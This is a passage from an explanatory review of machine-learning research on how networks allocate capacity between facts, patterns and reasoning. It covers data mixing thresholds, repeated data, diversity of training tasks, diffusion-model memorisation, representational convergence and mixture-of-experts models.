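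A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies in the mixture, gave these results, averaged over three runs:

| Mixing ratio | Details recalled correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

Random guessing scores 0.44 per cent, so at a ratio of 0.2 the model had learned nothing measurable about these people. The change was even more abrupt for a model with 410 million parameters, given 1.28 million biographies, which recalled almost nothing at a ratio of 0.3 and about 80 per cent at 0.4. When Gu and colleagues fixed the ratio and varied model size, they found a similar jump at a particular size.

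Longer training did not remove the threshold. At a ratio of 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on 512 billion tokens, which gave each biography about 3,000 exposures, and it still recalled almost nothing. The larger model also recalled almost nothing after about 200 exposures. Above a ratio of 0.4, halving the ratio roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, but below 0.4 the training needed grew at least exponentially as the ratio fell.

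The models had enough capacity to store the facts. Each person's five details contain about 46 bits of information, so the details of 320,000 people contain about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model could store 140 million bits, nearly ten times as much.

The same pattern appeared in tasks with rules, such as calculating the slope of a line through two points and finding the largest of 30 numbers. At a high enough ratio, the 70-million-parameter model reached 60 per cent accuracy on the second task after training on fewer than 3,500 of the 10⁶⁰ possible lists. It must therefore have learned a procedure, which it failed to do when the ratio was too low.

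### The value of one more bit

Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack of limited size with the most valuable items. A fully trained network should use each bit of capacity where it lowers the total loss most. If r is the mixing ratio, then:

total loss = r × loss on biographies + (1 − r) × loss on web text

Suppose each fact is relevant to a share p of the predictions in the biographies. Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the loss on biographies by p, and therefore lowers the total loss by:

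r × p

For web text, they assume the usual scaling law, in which the loss falls with capacity M as C + A/M^α, so each additional bit is worth less than the one before. Taking the derivative, one more bit lowers the total loss by:

(1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1)

The threshold is where these two values are equal:

r/(1 − r) = αA ÷ (p × M^(α+1))

Below this ratio, each bit of capacity is more useful for web text than for biographies, so the network stores no biographies even if it has room for all of them. All the facts in the biographies have the same frequency, so they all become worth storing at this same ratio, which explains the sudden jump. Without web text, nothing else competes for the capacity, and the amount stored grows in proportion to the size of the network.

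A larger network has already captured more of the common patterns in web text, so spending another bit of capacity there reduces its loss by less, and its threshold is lower. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, so doubling a network's size should divide r/(1 − r) at the threshold by 2^1.283, or about 2.4. If a network needs a mixing ratio of 5 per cent, one twice as large should need about 2 per cent.

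They tested this with 10,000 biographies in 100 groups, some much more frequent than others. The frequency at which a model started to recall a group was inversely proportional to model size to the power of 1.15, fairly close to the predicted 1.28. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could also answer questions about less popular topics, although popularity was measured by Wikipedia page views, not frequency in the training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a similar pattern of recall in released models but notes that observation alone cannot establish that frequency is the cause.

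The formula is less accurate at relating the two main experiments. The larger model had about six times as many parameters as the smaller one and four times as many biographies, so each fact was a quarter as frequent. If the smaller model's threshold is 0.3, the formula predicts about 0.15 for the larger one, but the actual threshold was between 0.3 and 0.4. Short training may be part of the reason, since the theory describes fully trained networks. At a ratio of 0.3, the larger model was trained on each biography only about 75 times, compared with 300 for the smaller.

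### Competition between ordinary sources

Real sources mix common facts with rare ones, so a network should cross many small thresholds instead of one large one. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, extend the idea of capacity allocation to this case. They assume that sources such as code, books and encyclopaedias share basic skills, and that each also has its own specialised skills, ranging from common to rare. As in Michaud and colleagues' theory, the network learns each source's skills from most to least common, stopping at a cutoff, but here the skills it learns from all sources must together fit within its capacity.

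Increasing one source's share of the data then moves its cutoff towards rarer skills and the other sources' cutoffs towards more common ones. If the loss from unlearned skills is proportional to the cutoff to the power of −0.3 in every source, doubling one source's share multiplies its capacity relative to another source's by about 1.7. The change is gradual because each additional skill is slightly less valuable than the last.

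The best training mixture often differs from the mixture the model will be tested on, although allocation alone implies that the two should be the same. Dai and Zheng therefore add a second term for each source, which falls as the network receives more data from that source. This shifts the best mixture towards sources that are harder to learn. Their formula fitted the losses of 64 models of 1 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of 17 sources, more closely than earlier formulas did. This supports the combined theory, but a good fit to losses does not show directly how a network allocates its capacity.

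### Making facts frequent enough to learn

If the threshold depends on the frequency of each fact, a developer can help a model by giving it fewer facts. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model at a mixing ratio of 0.2. They discarded some of the 1.28 million biographies at random and repeated the rest more often to keep the biographies' share of the tokens the same.

| Biographies kept | Recall, as a share of the full set |
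|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

Removing almost half of the useful data raised recall from nothing to about 40 per cent. Keeping slightly more put the model back below the threshold. When only a quarter of the biographies were kept, the model learned nearly all of those, but there were fewer to learn.

The other remedy is to state the facts more briefly. Gu and colleagues tested this on the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, adding short entries that contained only a name, birth date and occupation. They kept the overall mixing ratio at 0.1. When the short entries came to 30 per cent of the length of the original biographies, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many facts. On the same data, discarding half of the biographies gave a fourfold improvement.

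Neither remedy greatly reduced general ability. But the first experiment does not clearly show the trade-off in capacity that the theory describes. The model's loss on web text was the same when it learned many biographies (50 per cent kept) as when it learned almost none (62.5 per cent kept). The biographies would have taken up only a few per cent of the model's capacity, so any effect on web text may have been too small to detect.

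### Do more exposures help?

Allen-Zhu and Li's networks recovered most of their useful knowledge with 1,000 exposures, while Gu and colleagues' smaller model learned almost nothing from 3,000. The mixing ratio cannot explain this difference, because useful text made up only 12.5 per cent of Allen-Zhu and Li's mixture, against 20 per cent in the run that failed. Model size is also an unlikely explanation. According to the theory, facts in a mixture should be harder for small networks to learn, but Allen-Zhu and Li used small useful sets in their junk experiments, including one of 50,000 people, which would fill a network of only a few million parameters.

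The filler text is the most likely reason. Once a network has learned the sentence templates in the junk biographies, almost everything left is random detail about people it will rarely encounter again. That leaves little use for spare capacity except storing the useful facts, so they are worth storing at almost any mixing ratio, and the junk only delays this. Web text, by contrast, contains a nearly endless supply of patterns. A small network can keep lowering its loss by learning more of them, and extra training on the same mixture does not make the useful biographies more valuable relative to those patterns.

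Neither study changed only the filler from junk biographies to web text, so this explanation still needs a direct test. If it is right, a source tag should help much less in Gu and colleagues' mixture, where the biographies already look quite different from the web pages.

Poor data can be a smaller problem than good text on other subjects, because random junk lengthens training, while good text can permanently keep a fact out of a small network. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that low-quality text harmed models trained with little computing power, but that large models trained for long enough tolerated it and even benefited from it. Large models have more capacity and can learn from fewer exposures, which are the two advantages that matter in the biography experiments.

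### Text that appears too often

Repetition helps a network store a fact, but too much of it can damage the rest of what the network learns. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early controlled study of this in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained models on 100 billion tokens. Usually, 90 per cent of the tokens were unique and the other 10 per cent were copies of a sample, which ranged from a large one repeated a few times to a tiny one repeated many times.

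The damage was greatest in between. When Hernandez and colleagues repeated 0.1 per cent of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well on new text as one with 400 million. A rough calculation shows why training might lead to such a bad result. The larger model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits) and the smaller one about 2.2, while text that a model has fully memorised has a loss of 0. If memorising the repeated 10 per cent makes the larger model as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average loss is:

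0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training can favour memorisation even then. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a tiny sample takes little capacity to memorise and that a large one appears too few times to be memorised, so a medium-sized sample would do the most damage.

Repeated data harmed copying more than general prediction. The copying test was to predict a paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times in a row, which a model can do by looking back at the earlier copies. When 3 per cent of the training data was repeated, some models did no better on this test than normal models a third of their size, while on ordinary text the harm was equivalent to shrinking the model by at most 15 per cent. In a single-layer model, the probability of completing "Potters" correctly on its later appearances fell from over 97 per cent to under 4 per cent.

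Hernandez and colleagues linked this to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. The heads' ability to find the earlier token fell by about as much as if the model had lost a third of its parameters. Memorising repeated text therefore seems to damage a mechanism that works on any text, though the researchers did not observe the mechanism's parameters being used to store memorised passages.

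All of these models trained on the same number of tokens, whatever their size. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training data in proportion to model size, mostly around 20 tokens per parameter. They again found the worst damage at a middling number of copies. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 copies, which raised the loss by only a few per cent. But an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 67 per cent of the computing power, so repeating a tenth of the data wasted about a third of the training. (The exact figure depends on a curve fitted to only six models.)

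Smaller models suffered the most damage from smaller samples repeated more times. For a model with 34 million parameters, the most damaging number of copies was about 1,400. The sample that most harmed the 344-million-parameter model had 4.5 million tokens. Even at 5 bits per token, storing it would take 23 million bits, about 7 per cent of the model's capacity at 1 bit per parameter, the rate for 100 exposures. A shortage of storage therefore probably does not explain all of the damage. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in linear regression with duplicated examples, where fitting the duplicates distorts the predictions for everything else.

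Moderate repetition of good text is much safer. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that about four passes through a dataset are nearly as good as new data. It also shows how repetition can mislead developers who use small trials to choose a data mixture. Zhou and colleagues mixed 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web text. A large share of Wikipedia text worked best in a short trial but badly in a full run, where it was repeated many more times. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the shortest trial's estimate of the best share of web text was off by 85 percentage points from the best share in the full run. When they shrank the Wikipedia set in the trial to match the number of repeats in the full run, the error fell to 10 points.

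### When toxic text helps

Developers often remove insulting or hateful text from training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this can leave a model with a poor internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxic output harder to suppress later.

The first experiment used a toy transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its directions overlapped heavily with those of other features. Adding examples of the group reduced the overlap, consistent with the finding that networks allocate more capacity to common features.

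Li and colleagues then trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts. They tested whether a linear classifier could detect toxic text from each attention head's activations. When 4chan text made up 25 per cent of the data, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more of them were especially accurate.

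Steering the models by shifting their activations away from the toxic direction as they generated text had the larger effect. The table compares a model trained only on filtered text with one whose training data was 10 per cent 4chan text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text shows how much the steering harms the model's general ability.

| Steering | Toxicity, filtered text only | Loss | Toxicity, with 4chan text | Loss |
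|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other model without steering, but less than half as toxic with weak steering, at almost the same loss. Comparing the two at the same steering strength exaggerates this advantage at higher strengths, where the 4chan model's loss rises faster. But even at a similar loss of about 2.9, its toxicity was 8.2, compared with 19.8 for the other model. Toxicity after steering began to rise again when 4chan text made up more than 10 per cent of the training data.

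Li and colleagues added the 4chan text to a constant amount of filtered text, so their experiment doesn't show that toxic text is worth including when it would displace better text from a fixed training budget. They also tested only one size of model, and a smaller network might have to give up more useful features to represent toxicity well.

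## Does more varied data lead networks to the same internal solution?

Clean data can still cover only a narrow range of cases, so an experiment can change how varied the data are while keeping them equally clean. Networks trained on more varied data tend to learn general methods, and networks trained on different samples of the same data can then give almost the same outputs. Establishing whether they also compute those outputs in the same way is much harder.

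### Picking a known task or solving a new one

Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using tasks that have a known best answer. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. A prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with eight random numbers and a value y, which is their weighted sum plus noise. The transformer has to predict each y from the examples before it.

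The researchers drew a fixed number of tasks at random and trained only on those, but generated new examples for every prompt. The network therefore never trained on the same prompt twice, and the amount of noise was the same in every run. There are two good methods for making the predictions:

- *Picking from known tasks*: compare the examples with every task in the training set, then average those tasks, giving the most weight to the ones that fit best. This achieves the lowest possible training loss but does badly on new tasks.
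- *Ridge regression*: calculate the weights directly from the examples, with a slight pull towards zero. This works for any task of this kind.

In the second method, the estimated weights are:

w = (XᵀX + s·I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X is the table of inputs in the prompt, y is the list of their values, s is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's loss closely matched that of the first method. With more tasks, the transformer moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then increased the amount of training without adding tasks. With about 1,000 to 16,384 tasks, extra training moved the transformer away from ridge regression. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra training moved it closer, even though the first method would have given a lower training loss.

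That network had eight layers and a width of 128, or about 1.6 million parameters in its layers. A smaller network, with four layers and a width of 64, had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Its threshold and parameter count were both one-eighth as large, so each network had roughly 50 to 100 parameters per task at its threshold.

Limited capacity does not seem to explain why networks switch. A task is only eight numbers, and at 3.6 bits per parameter, 50 to 100 parameters could store each number to more than 20 bits, far more precision than noisy examples require. Widening the larger network also left its threshold unchanged, although widening or deepening the smaller one raised it. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy.

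Raventós and colleagues also measured the loss along a straight line between the parameters of pairs of trained networks, to see whether a region of high loss separated them. They found high loss between networks trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks and networks trained on unlimited tasks. Networks trained on many tasks were in the same low-loss region as those trained on unlimited tasks. This is evidence that more varied tasks changed the networks' internal solution as well as their outputs.

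### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict when a network will use each method. They tested regression, a classification task and a task of estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. In their theory, the balance between the two methods depends on:

preference for known tasks = γ × N^(1−α) × loss advantage − extra complexity

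N is the number of training steps, and γ and α are fitted constants. The loss advantage is how much better the first method does on the training tasks. The extra complexity is how much longer its description is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated description length by compressing the code and data for each method. A third fitted constant sets the weight given to complexity. The list of known tasks grows with every task added, while the general method's description stays the same length.

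With only these three constants, the formula predicted the outputs of trained transformers very closely, including in runs the researchers had not used to fit it. In regression, it explained 97 per cent of the variance on average.

The formula implies that networks should use the general method first and switch to known tasks later, because the loss advantage counts for more as training continues. (In grokking the order is reversed, probably because a network can fit repeated examples one by one, whereas here every prompt is new.) The switch should come at:

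N = (extra complexity ÷ (γ × loss advantage))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, doubling the extra complexity would delay the switch fourfold. Adding tasks also shrinks the loss advantage, and halving that advantage would delay the switch fourfold again. With enough variety, the switch may come too late to observe.

The two groups disagree about what longer training does above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues concluded that it only brings a network closer to the general method, and they saw no reversal when they trained their smaller network for 2 million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift back towards known tasks even at high variety, but they showed this for the urn task and not for regression. If their formula is right, the threshold depends partly on how long the researchers trained the network.

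Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks with wider feed-forward layers relied more on known tasks. Larger networks therefore need more variety, or a shorter training run, to keep the general method. *Facts in Stats* (2025) compared transformers with 1, 4 and 10 layers, trained on facts that appeared in more or less varied contexts. Deeper networks learned faster, but at the lowest variety, networks of every depth failed to recall the facts in sequences unlike the training data.

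### Two networks, two sets of faces

Training two networks on different data tests more directly whether they reach the same solution. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues did this with diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). They removed near-duplicates from a collection of face photographs, shrunk to 80 × 80 pixels, and divided the rest into two sets with no image in common. They trained a network with 7.6 million parameters on each set, then had both generate images from the same random noise.

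With 1 to 100 images each, the networks produced near-copies of their own training images. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of those images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble either network's training images. The same happened with bedroom images, using 20,000 per network and a different design with only 700,000 parameters.

A network of 7.6 million parameters could hold about 27 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. That is 270,000 bits for each of 100 images but only 270 for each of 100,000, far too few for exact copies. (That rate is for transformers, so it is only a rough guide here.)

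The two networks sometimes produced different faces from the same starting noise, after following the same path for about half of the process. Even when networks agree, they may not have learned the true distribution of images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks remove noise by preserving wave-like patterns along edges and across smooth areas. This suits photographs, but the networks also did it on simple pictures of disks, where it was not the best method.

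Kadkhodaie and colleagues then rearranged the pixels of every face in the same random way. This loses no information, so a perfect method would do equally well on the scrambled faces, but the network did much worse. The architecture and training method therefore help determine what a network learns. Two networks that share both may agree partly for that reason, not only because they learned from similar data.

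### Why memorisation starts later with more images

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained similar networks on between 128 and 32,768 images of faces at 32 × 32 pixels. They counted a generated face as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

A network with 4 million parameters generated good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many images it trained on. Memorisation began after roughly 300 steps per training image. Between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps, a network trained on 1,000 images therefore generates good faces without copying. With 10,000 images, this period lasts until about 3 million steps.

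A larger training set still delayed memorisation when every step used the entire set, so the delay is not simply due to the network seeing each image less often. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the function the network has to learn. A function that reproduces the training images exactly has to change very sharply between them. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the smooth function here is close to the one that describes faces in general.

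The researchers also varied the network's size separately, using 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. Each doubling of the width roughly quadrupled the parameters and halved both the time needed to generate good images and the time before memorising began. By these figures, the two times coincide at around 330 images, whatever the width. With fewer images, the network starts memorising before it can generate good new faces.

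A network cannot memorise a large enough set of images however long it trains, and larger networks should need a larger set before memorisation becomes impossible. Either limited capacity or limited training time can therefore prevent memorisation, as in text and arithmetic. The tested sizes span only a factor of 16, and the step counts would be much lower with Adam, the training method most developers use.

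### Do large models come to represent the world in the same way?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that as networks grow, their internal representations become more alike, even between models trained on images and models trained on text. They suggest that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and name the hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality.

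To test this, researchers give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the matching captions. They compare how each model arranges the same items rather than comparing activations directly, because the two models have different widths and their dimensions have no common meaning. One measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities between items.

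In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger models can score higher without being more alike. First, CKA between unrelated representations rises with the ratio of dimensions to items, and some models in the original comparison had eight times as many dimensions as items. Second, researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 pairs of layers, so the best score will be fairly high by chance.

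They corrected for both by shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and repeating the whole calculation many times. Only a score above 95 per cent of the shuffled ones counts:

corrected score = (score − shuffled threshold) ÷ (1 − shuffled threshold)

If the raw score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2. A score below the threshold counts as zero.

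Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA scores no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Models increasingly agreed on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are. The researchers therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They acknowledge that similarity scores have no true scale to check against.

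Even this agreement may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to millions. When models were compared on a small, fixed number of each item's nearest neighbours, agreement fell between vision and language models but remained stable between models of the same type. Agreement across types remained stable only when the neighbourhood grew to 1 per cent of all items, or 10,000 neighbours in a set of a million. Two models might both place a photograph of a dog near other dogs, for example, but differ in which dogs they place closest to it.

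Language models can also score as similar without having learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems and found an average CKA of 0.61. Untrained versions with random parameters scored 0.86. They also shared 59 per cent of their neighbours, compared with 44 per cent for the trained models. Shuffling would probably not remove this effect, because untrained networks still tend to give similar activations to similar texts. A baseline for learned similarity should therefore include untrained networks as well as shuffling. This is less of a concern when comparing pictures with captions, which have little in common as raw inputs.

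Other critics question what the scores mean. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot settle what a representation is about. For example, a direction that responds to dogs and sometimes to foxes could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or "dogs or foxes".

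*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the link to an ideal reality. Huh and colleagues describe that reality as a probability distribution over events. The paper argues that representations cannot converge to a distribution, because a distribution is not a representation. These objections do not affect the finding about shared neighbours, but they weaken the claim that models share neighbours because they are approaching the truth.

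### The same picture from two different networks

Similar outputs can also come from very different mechanisms. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. Each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture.

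The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The networks that generated the pictures started small and grew through random changes. Kumar and colleagues made the second network by giving the same architecture new random parameters and training it with gradient descent to match the skull.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different neurons controlled features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one parameter could open or close the mouth while leaving a recognisable skull. In the trained network, almost nothing was symmetrical before the final layer, and changing any parameter distorted the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, because the network computes one concept in several unconnected pieces (fractured)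 and those pieces interfere with unrelated ones (entangled). They also checked combinations of neurons for order that individual neurons might not show, but the patterns were still fragmented.

This proves that outputs do not determine internal structure, but it is weak evidence about the effect of variety, because the trained network learned only one picture. It never had to draw a second skull, so training did little to favor representing symmetry once and reusing it. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, and eventually trillions, to see whether its fragmented representations unite. They did not run this experiment, and they think more examples might instead produce more fragments with a lower loss. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries another approach, adding a term to the training loss intended to produce regular patterns like those in the evolved networks.

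The evidence from large models is weaker. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign of separate mechanisms for adding different things, but a model could also have one mechanism for addition and sometimes fail to use it. GPT-4 answered both problems correctly, which could mean either that separate mechanisms had merged or that they now covered more cases. Studies of internal mechanisms are more informative, and Kumar and colleagues cite several in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of one general procedure.

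A high similarity score cannot rule out this kind of fragmentation. The score shows that two networks arrange a particular set of inputs more similarly than some baseline, but they may compute that arrangement differently. To show that they share a mechanism, researchers would have to change matching parts of both networks and check that the outputs change in the same way.

### Changing size and variety separately

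Several studies vary model size and data variety independently, but mostly in small networks and by measuring outputs. Comparisons of released models cannot separate the two factors, because larger models usually also differ in their training data. Two further studies change one factor at a time. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) trained eight versions of a vision model and compared them with recordings of brain activity. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of different sizes. These heads developed more similarly in larger models.

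| Study | Change in variety | Change in size | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | number of tasks | depth and width | mainly outputs |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | number of tasks | width of feed-forward layers | outputs |
| *Facts in Stats* | variety of contexts | 1, 4 or 10 layers | outputs |
| Bonnaire and colleagues | number of faces | 1, 4 or 16 million parameters | outputs |
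| Kadkhodaie and colleagues | number of images | only together with image resolution | mainly outputs |
| *Disentangling the Factors* | type of image, in one comparison | parameters, in another | similarity to brain activity |
| *Toward a Theory of Generalizability* | none | parameters | development of attention heads |
| Gröger and colleagues | uncontrolled | uncontrolled | internal similarity |

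In the two image-generation studies, adding images increased both the amount of data and its variety. Raventós and colleagues increased only the amount of data, by adding prompts without adding tasks, and found opposite effects on either side of the threshold.

None of these studies trained networks of many sizes on data of varying breadth and compared their internal representations. Raventós and colleagues came closest by comparing parameters, but only for one type of task. The claim that larger models trained on broader data converge internally therefore rests on released models, which differ in size, data and training method all at once.

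## Does spare capacity favour recall over reasoning?

A network with spare capacity may use it mainly to store facts, in which case a larger model would recall more without reasoning any better. Recall means producing an answer that was in the training data, such as the name of a capital city, while reasoning means working out an answer that was not in the data. Several experiments find that extra parameters improve recall more reliably than reasoning. The evidence that extra parameters make reasoning worse is weaker, partly because many reasoning tests also depend on remembered facts.

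### Tiny networks that add but cannot remember

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained four transformers that read text one character at a time. In the arithmetic task, the networks learned to add and subtract the numbers 0 to 9. Barron and White withheld 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5 from training and later tested each problem ten times. In the memory task, the networks learned 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y". A third set trained on both tasks together.

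| Parameters | Withheld sums, arithmetic only | Capitals, memory only | Withheld sums, both tasks | Capitals, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,500 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 | 2.0% |
| about 5,300 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 87.6% |
| about 20,000 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Barron and White conclude that the smallest network had to learn a rule because it could not store the answers. A rough calculation gives this some support. Each of the 196 training answers has 19 possible values, so together they carry at most about 830 bits. At Song and Ye's 0.785 bits per parameter, they would fill 73 per cent of the smallest network's capacity but only 20 per cent of the next one's. Song and Ye's networks could not, in any practical time, memorise data that filled much more than half of their capacity, so the smallest network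 may have found the rule first because memorising was too slow. The calculation is only suggestive, because it uses a rate measured on different networks.

The result is too narrow to apply to language models. Only four problems were withheld, and when Barron and White tried numbers up to 19, the smallest network got none of the new additions right and only 4.75 per cent of the subtractions. It had filled in missing entries in an addition table without learning how to add. They also reported each network's best score from tests during training, and those tests included the withheld problems. The largest network had a learning rate 1,000 times lower than the others, which might explain its failure, although the two middle networks failed with the same settings as the smallest.

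The networks also had only 98 additions and 98 subtractions to learn from. In the modular arithmetic experiments, large networks learned the rule from a few thousand examples but failed to learn it when they had too few. The failure after training on both tasks adds little evidence, because the three larger networks had already failed on arithmetic alone, and the smallest got only 31 per cent of all additions right.

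### More parameters without more computation

Mixture-of-experts models allow a better test, because adding experts does not add computation per token. The biography experiments showed that idle experts still store facts. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) asked whether such experts also help with reasoning.

For a single-layer model, they proved that the two abilities have different requirements. To memorise n arbitrary labels, a model of width m with K experts needs roughly this many active parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

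n/K + K × m

With a million labels, a width of 100 and 100 experts, this comes to 20,000, whereas a dense model would need about a million. The reasoning task was to decide whether two points in a graph (a set of points joined by links) have a neighbour in common. Below a certain width, no number of experts is enough, because the experts work only on what attention has already compressed into a vector of that width.

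Experiments with 12-layer models gave similar results. In one task, models memorised a phone book of up to 3 million invented names and numbers. The largest phone book a model could learn depended on its total parameters, even when each token used only 2 of 64 experts. In the other, models had to find the shortest path through new graphs with 50 points. Extra experts helped little here, and accuracy followed the number of active parameters.

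Jelassi and colleagues then trained models on about 65 billion tokens of general or mathematical text. Mixture-of-experts models matched dense models with the same total parameters on questions about world knowledge, but did worse on common sense and mathematics. Among models with the same loss on new text, the two designs scored about equally well on reasoning, and the mixture-of-experts models scored higher on world knowledge. The weaker results in common sense and mathematics therefore do not show that experts harmed reasoning.

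Wider models in these experiments always had more active parameters, so the results cannot show whether width or the number of active parameters matters. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) separated the two by also varying how many experts processed each token, from 2 to 16. They trained every model on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer.

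Adding experts kept lowering the loss on new text and raising scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose and then fell, peaking at about 20 tokens per total parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters for this amount of data. At the same ratio, models that used more experts per token did better on the word problems, so reasoning also benefited from more computation.

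The decline on GSM8K persisted after trial-and-error training on similar problems. It also persisted when each model answered every question 128 times and the researchers took the most common answer. Models trained mostly on code showed a related pattern on programming tests. Adding experts helped when models had few active parameters, but when they had many active parameters, models with fewer experts did better.

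Nakamura and colleagues suggest that with too many experts, each one trains on too little data to learn to reason. But they did not vary the amount of data, so the peak could reflect the number of parameters as much as the ratio of tokens to parameters. They expect that a larger corpus might favour more experts, even for reasoning. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 16 and 21 tokens per total parameter, are close to the reported peak of 20, but no one has shown that the peak stays there for models of that size.

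The division of tests into recall and reasoning is also partly arbitrary. Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short description, as a memory test, while Jelassi and colleagues count it as a reasoning test.

Reasoning, and not only storing facts, may take many parameters. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could infer missing links in a graph of facts by combining several known ones. Models could be too small or too large for this task, and the best size grew in proportion to the complexity of searching the graph. A model of the best size handled at most about 0.008 bits of this complexity per parameter, compared with 2 bits per parameter for stored facts, although the two figures measure different things.

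### Removing what a model uses to recite

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether recall and reasoning use different parameters, which comparing models of different sizes cannot show. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they removed parts of a trained model's parameters, choosing the parts by curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in a particular direction.

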